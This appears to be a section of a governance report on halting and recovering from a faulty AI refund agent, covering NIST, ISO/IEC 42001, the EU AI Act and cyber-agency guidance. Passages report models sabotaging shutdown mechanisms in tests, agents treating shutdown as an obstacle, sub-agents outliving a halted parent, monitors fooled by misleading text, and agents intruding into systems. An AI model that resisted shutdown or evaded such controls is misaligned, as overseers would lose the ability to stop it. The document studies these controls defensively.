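The shop first notifies whoever can still limit the loss, in this case the payment service. It then tells finance and customer support, followed by the affected customers, and regulators or police where the law or the shop's own criteria require it. Nelson and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what to report, to whom and when. The payment service may have no duty to answer an urgent call at 9:31 unless its contract with the shop requires it to.

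### Three kinds of rollback

Rolling back the agent means restoring its earlier prompt, model version and tool settings. *Manage*, a chapter in the online guide *Building Agentic Enterprise*, calls this the easy layer because ordinary software-release tools can handle it. The shop also has to check the agent's memory.

Rolling back data is harder. The shop's database now shows 47 returns that never happened, and the stock count includes goods still in customers' homes. Restoring the 9:00 backup would remove these errors but also erase the 13 legitimate refunds and every order customers have placed since. Nelson and colleagues advise weighing speed, precision and reliability when choosing a recovery action, for example when deciding whether to restore only the affected files or all of them. Precision matters more here, so staff should correct the 47 entries one by one.

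The agent's effects on other people are outside the shop's systems, so restoring a backup does not undo them. Customers have received money, or emails promising it, and some may already have spent the money. An opinion article in Gulf News advises businesses to check whether each payment is pending, completed or can still be stopped.

### Sorting the 47 refunds

When the agent halts at 9:30, its wrong refunds are in three states. The queue holds 20 refunds, 15 of them wrong. Of the 40 refunds released at 9:20, 32 were wrong; 12 of those have already reached customers' accounts, and the other 20 have not.

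| State at 9:30 | Wrong refunds | Value | What the shop does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queued at the payment service | 15 | $900 | Cancels them | Nobody holds the 9:40 release |
| Sent but still pending | 20 | $1,200 | Asks the payment service to recall them | The payment completes first |
| Paid | 12 | $720 | Takes compensating actions | The customer refuses or can't repay |
| **Total** | **47** | **$2,820** | | |

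The shop should work down the table, starting with the queued refunds, because they have the nearest deadline and need only the payment service's cooperation. If every cancellation and recall succeeds, the shop still has to recover $720, about a quarter of the total. If five recalls fail, it needs compensating actions for 17 refunds, worth $1,020. If nobody holds the queue or requests a recall in time, it needs them for all 47 refunds.

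As a compensating action for a refund already paid, the shop could ask the customer to send the money back, offer to let them return the goods after all, or deduct the amount from their store credit. It may also write off the refund if chasing it would cost more than $60. None of these restores the earlier situation exactly, because even a customer who repays has had to deal with the shop's mistake.

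Compensating actions can also cause new harm. A clerk who tries to reclaim all 60 refunds will demand money from 13 people who were entitled to it. Staff therefore have to check each refund against the warehouse scans. They also have to log each recovery under the payment's reference number so that no one asks for the same $60 twice.

### Conditions for a restart

The shop should not restart the agent just because the payments have stopped. Nelson and colleagues recommend fixing the root causes before a restored system goes back into use, checking that the restoration worked, and monitoring the system afterwards. For agents, the October practices add that operators should confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work, and resume only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI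 incident practices*.

For the refund agent, the written conditions might be:

- The restored prompt rejects the 47 wrong claims and approves the 13 legitimate ones in a test that moves no money.
- Finance confirms that no wrong refund is still in the queue.
- An engineer has checked the agent's memory and tested the hard stop.
- A manager who did not edit the prompt approves the restart and records any remaining risk.

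After the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI resumed work in stages, reviewing the paused workloads one at a time to decide which could safely continue. The shop could also resume in stages by having a clerk approve the agent's first 100 refunds. If staff can't tell whether it is safe to continue, a sensible default is to follow the advice OpenAI gives users in *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* and "leave the task stopped". If the stop lasts for days, the shop also needs a plan for the waiting customers.

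The procedure ends with a review, in which staff write up the incident, the response and the lessons. They also ask why the edited prompt went live without a test and why a warehouse clerk noticed the problem before the monitoring detected it. Building an Agentic Enterprise recommends that every incident add at least one case to the agent's standing set of tests, so that the shop catches the same mistake before the next release.

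### Weighing a stop against its cost

An automatic trigger can detect a mismatch between refunds and returns, but not its cause. The cause might be fraud, a misread policy or a broken scanner, and each calls for a different response. OpenAI likewise says that a flag from its monitoring means only that someone needs to review the agent's actions.

Building an Agentic Enterprise describes the decision during an incident as a choice between stopping the agent and constraining it, for instance by removing some of its tools or requiring human approval. If the wrong refunds were all for shoes, the shop could send shoe claims to clerks and let the agent handle the rest.

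A broad stop can do more harm than the fault. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, by an executive of the software vendor ThoughtSpot, argues that shutting down a company's AI systems to stop one misbehaving agent would halt work across the business. That is a good argument against having only a company-wide switch, but a weaker one against a switch for one agent. Halting the refund agent mainly delays refunds, while leaving it running that morning cost the shop about $94 a minute.

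The delay still matters to customers, so the procedure has to specify who will do the agent's work. The agent pays 120 refunds an hour. A clerk who needs five minutes for each claim can handle 12 an hour, so the shop would need ten clerks to keep up. With three clerks, the backlog would grow by 84 claims an hour. The procedure could therefore have clerks start with customers whose parcels have already arrived and tell the others to expect a wait.

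### Drift and bias

A written procedure suits harm that builds up slowly, such as harm from drift. Drift is a gradual change in how well an agent performs, which can happen when customers' claims change or the agent's memory fills with bad examples. Suppose 1% of the agent's refunds become wrong. The shop would lose $1,728 a day on about 29 wrong refunds, or $51,840 over 30 days, far more than it lost on the morning of the faulty prompt. A trigger set to catch sudden surges would miss these errors because the agent makes only about one an hour.

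Speed matters much less here, because halting the agent in one second instead of ten minutes would save about $12 on average. A regular check, such as having a clerk re-examine 200 random refunds each week, helps more, as does a rule about what error rate justifies a stop. At a 1% error rate, the clerk would expect to find two wrong refunds in the sample. That is too few to prove much in one week, so the procedure should also require comparing results over several weeks.

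Bias can be harder to judge because there may be no single wrong decision. If the agent rejects more claims from one neighbourhood than from another, the cause might be unfair treatment or a local fraud ring. Someone has to compare similar claims and decide which. The *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (2026), a slide presentation from the investment organisation In-Q-Tel, includes a practice exercise in which a data scientist discovers bias in a tool for detecting faked videos.

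Turning off a biased agent doesn't help the people it has already rejected. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* gives the example of a hiring agent that wrongly screens out candidates. The employer may have to find the affected vacancies, hold back rejection emails, reopen applications and reassess them with corrected criteria. The refund shop would likewise have to reopen the claims it rejected unfairly and pay the customers. A technical stop can't make these corrections, because they require new decisions about individual people.

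But a procedure doesn't detect slow harm by itself. If nobody does the weekly check, the shop may not learn of the problem until customers complain.

### How procedures fail

The simplest failure is that nobody is on call. If the agent goes wrong at 2 a.m. on a Sunday and the first employee reads the alert at 8 a.m., the agent can issue 720 wrong refunds totaling $43,200 in those six hours. Having someone on call at all times may not solve the problem for faster agents. MeriTalk reports that participants in a NIST workshop on AI incidents warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react.

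Unclear authority to stop the agent delays the shutdown even when everyone is awake. The engineer may wait for a manager, who waits for the software vendor to confirm the fault. Every 15 minutes of delay allows another 30 refunds, worth $1,800.

Staff may also be reluctant to stop a useful system. Stopping it immediately creates a queue of angry customers, while the harm from leaving it on is uncertain. Whoever orders an unnecessary stop may also expect blame. Staff are more reluctant if no one remembers how to do the work by hand. A default rule like OpenAI's helps because the person who stops the agent is following an instruction, and anyone who wants to keep it running has to justify that.

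Other failures stay hidden until an emergency. If the phone number for the payment service is out of date, the engineer may not be able to cancel 15 refunds before the 9:40 release. If nobody has ever restored the order database from its backup, staff may discover during the incident that the backup is damaged. Nelson and colleagues recommend testing backups routinely and checking them for corruption or tampering before using them in a recovery.

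Figures on real response times are patchy. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, lists three long delays in 2026, which it attributes to the AI companies involved. A false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, OpenAI notified Australia of a breach after 84 days, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach that its Gemini model had caused in May. These are delays in detection, notification and confirmation, so they don't show how quickly a company can halt an agent once it knows of a problem. They suggest that noticing a problem can take much longer than stopping the agent. If the refund agent's 1% error rate went unnoticed for 72 days, it would cost the shop about $124,000.

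The available surveys come from organisations with an interest in the subject, and they record what managers say rather than what happened in an incident. In a survey by WanAware, a vendor of monitoring software, nine in ten IT leaders said they could find and remove rogue agents, according to IT Brew's *How to catch and kill a rogue agent*. Only 26% expected to be able to tell within minutes what those agents had affected, which the refund shop would need to do before the 9:40 release. *When the Payroll Agent Has to Stop* cites surveys by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, in which 68% of organisations could not clearly tell human activity from that of AI agents and only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents. An organisation that can't tell which actions were the agent's will struggle to work out which ones to reverse.

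## What do NIST's AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 require about stopping an AI system?

Neither document requires a kill switch. Under NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), organisations should have some means of deactivating an AI system that misbehaves, and should decide who is responsible for using it. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, requires organisations to assess the risks of their AI systems and choose controls against them, which could include a kill switch. The refund shop might therefore satisfy either document with a switch that works in seconds, or with a slower manual process that it judges good enough.

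### The standing of NIST's framework

The AI RMF, which NIST released in January 2023, does not strictly require anything. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes it as intended for voluntary use. The framework has four functions, Govern, Map, Measure and Manage, which are divided into numbered subcategories that each describe an outcome in a sentence or two. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the chapter that lists them, says that the actions are not a checklist and that some organisations may apply only a selection.

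NIST's companion website, the Playbook, suggests actions for each subcategory, and NIST says readers can use as many or as few as they like. A company can therefore say it uses the AI RMF without adopting any of the provisions on stopping an AI system. A customer relying on that claim should ask which subcategories the company has adopted.

NIST is also revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, according to a notice on the web version of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). None of those subjects appears in the subcategories on stopping, so NIST can comply without changing them. In February 2026 the American Bankers Association and eight other industry groups, worried about wider changes, urged the Commerce Department, NIST's parent, to keep the core structure while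 it prepared "targeted modifications", according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, associations ask administration to retain AI risk management framework* (2026).

The new version is still in progress, according to NIST's website, and an updated Playbook will follow. A minor revision would be version 1.1 under the numbering scheme in NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*. A company that cites a subcategory in its shutdown procedure should record which version of the framework it used.

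### Deactivation under MANAGE 2.4

MANAGE 2.4 deals most directly with stopping. It calls for mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use, and for organisations to assign responsibilities and make sure people understand them. For the refund agent, superseding could mean sending claims to clerks instead, disengaging could mean removing its payment tool while it continues to sort claims, and deactivating would mean stopping it altogether.

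A kill switch that nobody is assigned to use would not meet the subcategory, nor would a list of responsible managers who have no way to cut the agent off. But the mechanism can be as crude as an engineer logging in and deleting the agent's payment key. Even if the deletion took as long to take effect as it did in Leon's tests, the shop could still claim to have met the subcategory.

NIST's Playbook says an organisation may need to deactivate an AI system when the system reaches the end of its life, when its risks exceed what the organisation tolerates, when the organisation cannot reduce the risks adequately, when the available remedies do not satisfy the law or other norms, or when nobody can find or apply a remedy for an impending risk in time. The Playbook also notes that a system can depart from its intended use without doing harm, so a departure need not lead to a stop.

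The Playbook suggests that organisations review each system's deactivation thresholds, plan for backup systems, and work out what else depends on the system before switching it off. It also suggests that, after a stop, they preserve evidence, look for the root cause, and apply set criteria before putting the system back into use. Most of this is a more general version of the shutdown procedure in the previous section.

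The thresholds matter most for the refund agent. Suppose the shop decides to halt it after ten refunds in an hour without a matching return. On the morning of the faulty prompt, the agent made 47 wrong refunds in 30 minutes, so it would have reached the threshold within seven minutes if the errors were evenly spread. An automatic trigger with timely warehouse data could have prevented about 37 wrong refunds, worth $2,220. If a clerk counted the mismatches once an hour, the threshold would have prevented none, because the duty manager had already halted the agent at 9:30. The Playbook's suggestion allows both arrangements.

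*AAGATE* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the AI RMF "non-prescriptive about specific technical implementations" and proposes a platform to carry it out. The platform routes all of an agent's outside actions through a single tool gateway. Monitoring programs watch for unusual behaviour and send signals to a controlling agent, which uses a decision tree to choose a response such as tracking, an alert or quarantine. In serious cases, the controlling agent can trigger a "millisecond kill-switch", which works through the gateway and the controls on outgoing network traffic.

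This design would satisfy MANAGE 2.4 if the shop also assigned people to run it. Its cut-off acts from outside the working agent, as a hard stop should. The trigger is less independent, because one of the monitors is an AI agent that uses prompts to identify problems, and the same text that misled the working agent might fool it too. Most of the researchers work for companies, and the paper presents a blueprint for others to test.

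### Unknown risks, monitoring and records

Under MANAGE 2.3, organisations should follow procedures for responding to risks they had not identified beforehand. This is useful for agents because nobody can list every way one might go wrong. If a fraudster finds a new trick for extracting refunds, the duty manager should be able to order a halt even if no rule covers that trick. The Playbook suggests verifying that contingency processes for deactivating systems exist, but it doesn't specify how.

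MANAGE 4.1 covers plans for monitoring a system after it goes into use. These should include ways to collect reports from users, appeal against and override decisions, respond to incidents and manage changes. The Playbook suggests red-teaming here "at a prescribed cadence", meaning that people regularly attack the system on purpose to find its weaknesses. But the organisation decides how often to do this, and the exercises could test how the agent handles false claims for years without anyone testing the stop button.

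Under MANAGE 4.3, organisations should tell the people concerned, including affected communities, about incidents and errors, and document how they tracked and recovered from them. The Playbook suggests keeping one database of errors and near-misses, with dates, severity and responses, and another of changes to the system, with the reason for each and how staff tested it. With the second database, an engineer at the refund shop looking for the cause at 9:30 could have seen at once that someone had edited the prompt at 9:00 and that the entry for testing was blank.

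### Retirement and outside suppliers

Under GOVERN 1.7, an organisation should have procedures for decommissioning AI systems and phasing them out safely, without adding to its risks. This mainly concerns retirement. For the shop, safe retirement would include cancelling the agent's credentials and scheduled jobs, because a forgotten payment key can still be stolen after the agent is gone. NIST's materials do not always separate retirement from an emergency stop. The Playbook's explanation of MANAGE 2.4 uses the phrase "deactivating/decommissioning", and NIST's slide presentation put kill switches beside decommissioning. The shop needs to keep the two apart in its own procedure, because the retirement step of wiping an agent's memory would destroy evidence during an incident.

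GOVERN 6.2 calls for contingency processes to handle failures or incidents in third-party data or AI systems that the organisation considers high-risk. If the shop rents its model from an AI company, this could cover a faulty model update or a sudden loss of service. It doesn't clearly cover the payment service, which supplies neither data nor an AI system in the ordinary sense, so the shop has to add that service and its queue to the plans on its own initiative.

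### What the Generative AI Profile adds

In July 2024 NIST released the final version of NIST AI 600-1, a supplement to the AI RMF for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images and other content. The actions it lists are suggestions, like those in the Playbook.

For MANAGE 2.4, the profile recommends setting specific criteria for deactivation and reviewing them regularly. When an incident meets the criteria, staff should escalate it to whoever has authority over risk in the organisation. The profile also recommends a plan for telling people that the system is going out of service, including the reasons, workarounds, contact details and a timeline for fixing the fault. Under GOVERN 1.7, it calls for protocols to ensure that generative AI systems can be deactivated when necessary, which is the plainest statement on stopping a system in NIST's AI risk guidance.

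The additions to GOVERN 6.2 are more practical. Their suggestions include regularly rehearsing the response to supplier incidents, testing fallback arrangements (which may be manual), and asking for response times in supplier contracts. The refund shop could phone the payment service in a drill, have clerks process claims by hand for an hour, and require in the contract that the service hold the queue within five minutes.

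The profile covers actions an agent takes by itself in less detail. According to the text reprinted in Open Casebook's *Risk Assessment and Mitigation in AI Compliance*, the profile's working group concentrated on governance, the origin of content, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. These priorities suit a chatbot that produces false or offensive text, but if an agent has a payment credential, the shop also needs to know which permissions to revoke and what will keep running afterwards.

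### How a kill switch enters ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, responsibilities, assessments and reviews through which an organisation manages its AI. Adopting the standard is voluntary, although a customer can demand it in a contract. An organisation that claims to conform has to meet every requirement in the main clauses, so it has less freedom to choose what to apply than a user of the AI RMF.

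Under ISO/IEC 42001, a kill switch can become a necessary control through the risk treatment process in clause 6.1.3. The organisation first assesses the risks of its AI systems, then decides how to treat each risk and which controls it needs. It compares those controls with a reference list in Annex A to check that it has missed nothing necessary. It records the outcome in a Statement of Applicability, which lists the necessary controls and justifies what was included and left out. Management must approve the treatment plan and accept the remaining risks.

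The refund shop might identify the risk that its agent pays wrong refunds faster than staff can notice them. It could treat this risk with a daily cap on refunds, a stop at the tool gateway and an on-call engineer. None of the 38 controls in Annex A is specifically about shutting a system down, so the shop would list the stop as a control of its own. It could instead decide that an hourly check by a clerk is enough. An auditor might question that reasoning but could not cite a clause that requires a kill switch.

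If a company's Statement of Applicability under ISO/IEC 42001 lists a stop at the gateway and its engineers never built one, an auditor can report the gap. The AI RMF doesn't require anyone to check whether a company did what it wrote down.

Clause 10.2, on corrective action, applies when the organisation finds a nonconformity, meaning a failure to meet a requirement. The organisation must bring the problem under control and deal with the consequences, then consider whether to remove the cause and check whether its actions worked. For the refund shop, this would cover halting the agent, reclaiming the money and finding out why an untested prompt went live.

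However, not every incident is a nonconformity. An agent's mistake qualifies only if it shows that the organisation has broken one of the standard's requirements or one it set for itself. If the shop forbids changing a prompt without a test, the 9:00 edit clearly broke that rule. Without such a rule, the shop could argue that it had already considered and accepted this kind of agent error.

### The operating controls and their guidance

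Three Annex A controls in ISO/IEC 42001 are relevant to stopping an AI system. A.6.2.6 requires the organisation to define and document what it needs for the system's continuing operation, including at least monitoring, repairs, updates and support. A.6.2.7 requires it to determine the technical documentation that users, partners and authorities need, and to provide it. A.8.4 requires a documented plan for telling users about incidents. An organisation may leave out a control that its risks don't make necessary, but it must give a reason.

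Annex B of ISO/IEC 42001 explains how to carry out the controls, and its guidance on technical documentation comes closest to a shutdown procedure. It suggests documenting a plan for managing failures, which can include a rollback plan and turning off features of the system. Both measures are optional, and a shop could document how to switch off the agent's payment feature without ever testing the procedure.

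NIST published a table matching each AI RMF subcategory with provisions in the final draft of ISO/IEC 42001, but the matches for stopping a system are loose. For MANAGE 2.4, on deactivation, the table lists guidance on responsible design and development, technical documentation, information for users, and intended use, all of which address deactivation at most indirectly. For GOVERN 1.7, on decommissioning, it lists only operation and monitoring. A company could therefore meet the ISO provisions in these rows without arranging any way to deactivate its agent, although someone using the table to fill in a compliance form might assume otherwise.

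### What a certificate attests

An organisation can ask an independent certification body to audit its AI management system. ISO writes the standard but doesn't issue the certificates. The auditors read documents, interview staff and look at a sample of records, then return for periodic checks while the certificate is valid. In the certificate, the certification body states that the management system met the standard's requirements within a defined scope.

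An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean that anyone has watched a particular agent stop. If a shop's own rules require a quarterly test of the kill switch, the auditor may ask for the test records, and missing records would count against the shop. If the rules don't require a test, the shop may pass without one. A certificate also applies only to the activities within its scope, so an AI company's certificate for developing its models gives no assurance about the harness, credentials or payment queue of a shop that rents a model.

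Certification is still useful because an audited company has at least had to name who is responsible for its AI systems and explain its choice of controls to an outsider. But a buyer who wants to know whether the refund agent can be stopped on a Sunday night should ask for the Statement of Applicability and the latest test record as well as the certificate.

The table lists the provisions with examples of evidence that the refund shop could offer for each. Neither document prescribes these particular records.

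| Provision | What it asks for | Evidence the shop could offer |
|---|---|---|
| AI RMF, MANAGE 2.3 | Procedures for responding to and recovering from unforeseen risks | A general halt procedure and notes from an exercise with an unfamiliar fault |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 2.4 | A working means of superseding, disengaging or deactivating the system, with assigned responsibilities | A kill switch or manual cut-off, its thresholds, and a list of who may use it |
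| AI RMF, MANAGE 4.1 | Monitoring plans that cover override, incident response, recovery and change | The monitoring plan, refund alerts and customers' appeals |
| AI RMF, MANAGE 4.3 | Communication of incidents, and documented tracking and recovery | The incident log and the messages sent to customers |
| AI RMF, GOVERN 1.7 | Safe decommissioning | A retirement checklist that shows cancelled keys and scheduled jobs |
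| AI RMF, GOVERN 6.2 | Contingency plans for high-risk third-party data and AI systems | A fallback for the rented model and the supplier's emergency contacts |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 6.1.3 | Risk treatment and a Statement of Applicability | The statement, with the reasons for including or omitting a stop |
| ISO/IEC 42001, clause 10.2 | Correction of nonconformities and, where needed, of their causes | A report on the untested prompt and proof that the fix worked |
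| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.6 | Documented arrangements for operation, monitoring and repair | The operating manual and the on-call schedule |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.6.2.7 | Technical documentation for those who need it | A failure plan with steps for rollback and for turning off payments |
| ISO/IEC 42001, A.8.4 | A plan for telling users about incidents | A contact list and draft messages |

### Speed, independence and testing

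A hard stop fits easily into either document, whether it is designed well or poorly, because both describe outcomes and responsibilities. Neither sets a time limit for halting, requires the stop to be independent of the agent, or specifies how often to test it.

The AI RMF's closest provision to a speed requirement is MEASURE 2.6. Under it, organisations should show that a system can fail safely, and their safety metrics should reflect "response times for AI system failures". It gives no figure, and a single figure would make little sense for both a refund agent and a film recommender. Each organisation has to set its own limit based on the loss it is willing to bear.

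The shop's agent pays out $120 a minute. If the shop will accept a loss of $600 after someone orders a stop, the time to halt can be at most five minutes ($600 divided by $120 a minute). This includes the payment queue, because time to halt runs until the agent's last effect on the world. A switch that stops the agent in two seconds but leaves 40 refunds to go out at the next release would result in a loss of $2,400, four times the limit. Two shops could both record their response times, as MEASURE 2.6 suggests, even if one takes five minutes and the other takes four hours, enough for 480 refunds worth $28,800.

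The AI RMF mentions independence only as a quality of people. MEASURE 1.3 asks for regular assessments that involve independent assessors or internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers. MANAGE 2.4 does not rule out a switch that the agent itself could undo, such as the file described earlier that the harness checks before each step. ISO/IEC 42001 also leaves the question of whether such a switch is acceptable to the risk assessment, and an assessor who thought of the refund agent as ordinary office software might never raise it.

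Under MEASURE 1.2, organisations should regularly assess how well their existing controls work, which would include a kill switch. ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits and management reviews at planned intervals. The organisation chooses the interval in both cases, and an audit can consist of reading the procedure without testing it.

It is reasonable to let each organisation decide how quickly a system must stop, because a fixed time limit would be too strict for some systems and too loose for others. The AI RMF has to serve hospitals, banks and small software companies, and the industry groups that wrote to the Commerce Department praised it for being flexible and non-prescriptive. But the need for flexibility does not explain why the documents don't call for organisations to set their own limit or to keep the stop out of the agent's reach, which would make sense for almost any agent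 that can act on the world.

### Standards that specify more of the engineering

NIST has written about automatic stops elsewhere. Its SP 800-53 is a large catalogue of security and privacy controls from which US federal agencies select, and which other organisations can use. Three of its entries describe something close to an engineered stop:

- **IR-4(5), automatic disabling of system,** calls for a configurable capability to disable a system automatically when it detects violations that the organisation has defined. NIST's explanation counts serious software errors among possible violations, so a sudden run of wrong refunds could qualify.
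- **SC-24, fail in known state,** calls for a system to fail into a state chosen in advance while preserving information about what it was doing. If the tool gateway crashed, the chosen state could be that no payment leaves, with a record of the refund in progress.
- **SI-17, fail-safe procedures,** calls for set responses to listed failures, such as a loss of communication between critical components. The response could be to shut down the agent or to alert an operator.

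These three controls are more specific than MANAGE 2.4. IR-4(5) requires the system to act by itself, so a procedure that relies on a manager phoning people can't satisfy it. The organisation still has to define details such as which violations count and which state is safe, and none of the three controls specifies how quickly the system must halt. Only SC-24 is in NIST's recommended starting set for high-impact systems, and an agency has to choose to add the other two. NIST also advises organisations to consider whether automatic disabling would conflict with the need to keep operating, which is the problem that false trips cause.

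SP 800-53 was written for information systems in general. NIST is now preparing versions for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay selects controls from the catalogue and adapts them to one type of system. The law firm briefing *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, from Crowell & Moring, says the series is meant to support adoption of the AI RMF. The planned overlays include separate ones for single-agent and multi-agent systems. These could fill the gap between the two NIST documents, for instance by adding an instruction to revoke an agent's credentials when it is disabled under IR-4(5).

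Participants at NIST's May 2026 workshop on AI incidents warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent that can reach several tools and services, ExecutiveGov reports. They wanted more attention to revoking credentials and to containment based on an agent's permissions. The October practices mentioned earlier, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), also include shutting down undesired activity among their ten points. The title uses "super intelligence" because an executive order tells agencies to write that instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

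ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, goes further than ISO/IEC 42001. It addresses the controllability of automated AI systems, meaning the ability of a person or another outside agent to intervene in how a system works. It covers whether a controller can observe and change the system's state, how control passes from the system to someone else, what resources that transfer takes, and how to check that it works.

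It helps to think of the stop as a transfer because clerks take over the refund agent's claims when it stops, and the growing backlog is one of the drawbacks of stopping it. The specification is a general framework for many types of automated system, so the shop would still have to supply its own numbers.

### A profile for agents and its critic

The *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, a 55-page document from the UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, may be the most detailed attempt to extend the AI RMF to agents. It keeps NIST's subcategories and adds advice about agents. Under GOVERN 1.7 and MANAGE 2.4, it recommends automatic emergency shutdowns when an agent crosses a threshold, manual shutdown as a last resort, and safeguards that prevent agents from getting around either. NIST's own text for MANAGE 2.4 doesn't specify an automatic trigger or protection from the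 agent.

Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy*, an essay whose author promotes a separate catalogue of 48 controls, calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework of its kind but finds its controls inadequate. The profile recommends that a person review an agent's work when it has run unsupervised for a certain time, made a certain number of calls to other services or received a request outside its scope. One of the essay's objections is that agents plan and act without natural pauses, so the important decisions have already been made when a checkpoint comes. It favors requiring approval before any action above a set level of risk.

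The objection is partly right. If a person reviewed the refund agent's work after every 20 payments, the agent could lose $1,200 before anyone looked. But software can interrupt an agent between steps because the harness runs each tool call separately, and the essay's gate depends on this. The gate would still work poorly for refunds because each payment is only $60. A gate set at $100 would let every wrong refund through, and one set at $50 would have clerks approving all 120 refunds an hour. A limit on total spending would work better, and the essay's catalogue includes one, called the Rate and Scope Limiter.

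The essay also argues that the profile doesn't explain how a kill switch would keep working against an agent that treats shutdown as an obstacle to its goal. It notes that the profile cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. But by the essay's account, the profile does recommend safeguards against circumvention, so the disagreement is about how much detail to give. For most companies, the missing detail would be an out-of-band switch that the agent has no permission to change.

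The essay's point about sub-agents, which echoes Kolt's warning, is stronger. It criticizes the profile for treating shutdown as the termination of a single entity, when "killing the parent does not recall the children". The essay instead proposes layers of controls. A kill switch halts the agent and saves its state, a quarantine isolates it while staff reverse its changes, and further controls keep compromised instructions from spreading between agents. This agrees with comments about containment at the NIST workshop. The essay doesn't specify how quickly its kill switch should halt an agent or how often to test it, so an organization that adopted these layers would have to decide both.

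## Which laws and official guidance ask for a technical stop?

The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States don't yet have a general law in force that requires companies to be able to stop an AI agent, although narrower kill-switch rules already apply to trading firms. The EU has passed such a law, but the relevant part doesn't apply until December 2027. The US Congress is considering one, and the UK relies on guidance.

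### The "stop" button in the EU's AI Act

Under Article 14(4)(e) of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk AI systems must enable the people overseeing a system to interrupt it through a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state.

This wording allows either kind of stop. An engineer who follows written steps to disable an agent could satisfy it if the steps leave the system halted and safe. The Act sets no time limit, but a regulator might doubt that a procedure lasting an hour is similar to pressing a button. The requirement also applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", so slower stops may be acceptable where a delay does little harm.

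Because Article 14 is about human oversight, paragraph 4(e) calls for a stop that a person can use, not an automatic trigger. This requirement does not shorten the time staff take to notice a problem and agree to stop the system.

A safe state may be harder to achieve than a halt. If the shop's button halted the agent but left refunds in the payment queue, compliance could depend on whether the queue counts as part of the AI system.

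The refund agent is probably not high-risk. The Act reserves that label for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and critical infrastructure, and for AI in certain regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would need a stop. The employer using it would have to assign oversight to competent people, and suspend use of the agent if there is reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights.

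Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

### What six cyber agencies recommend

In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre, two US agencies and one agency each from Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued guidance that is more specific about agents. The guidance is on the website of the Australian Signals Directorate, the centre's parent body, and its recommendations are voluntary.

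**Interruption.** The agencies recommend that people be able to watch an agent live and interrupt it mid-task. They also recommend limits that cut off long-running tasks, and human approval before any high-impact action.

**Fail-safe defaults.** By default, an agent should stop and refer to a person when it is uncertain what to do. This is weaker than a hard stop if the model has to recognise its own uncertainty. On the morning of the faulty prompt, the refund agent might have seen nothing uncertain in the claims it was wrongly approving. The shop could instead have the harness send any refund without a matching warehouse scan to a clerk. That would fit the agencies' advice that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

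The agencies recommend "trigger-action protocols" that reduce an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, if refunds began to exceed returns, the tool gateway could lower the agent's limit from 120 refunds an hour to ten. A false alarm would then slow the service without stopping it. The agencies also advise organisations to prohibit agents from changing their own privileges, which partly provides the independence that NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 leave out.

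Restricting permissions works only if services recheck them at each request. In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a customer support agent relies on approvals stored when it started. An attacker who has taken over a connected scheduling tool uses those old approvals to reach account functions, then moves on to neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

The agencies recommend that organisations keep earlier versions of an agent so that they can roll back to known-good behaviour. They also suggest classifying an agent's actions by how reversible they are and setting safeguards for each class.

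They also want organisations to develop and test incident response procedures, so their approach combines engineered stops with documented ones. But they don't specify how quickly an agent should stop. They also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which arguably excludes an agent that can pay out money without approval.

### The UK's advice to "pull the plug"

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published its own interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents did things nobody had approved. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC tells organisations they should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately. This is stricter about speed than Article 14, though it doesn't specify a number of seconds.

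The NCSC adds that ending the agent's process may not be enough. It recommends controls that quickly restrict network access and cut the agent's link to the infrastructure that runs the model. At the refund shop, restricting network access would block any refund the model had requested before its link was cut, but the payment queue would still need a separate hold.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC also advises running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible. That should make it easier to cut one off without losing the others. The advice includes a four-level scale of network restrictions. At the strictest level, the agent has no outside network access and uses a locally hosted model. Cutting the network might leave such an agent connected to its model, so staff would need a separate way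 to stop the model.

The NCSC also wants named people or groups to be responsible for an agent's activity. It suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours and extend them to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

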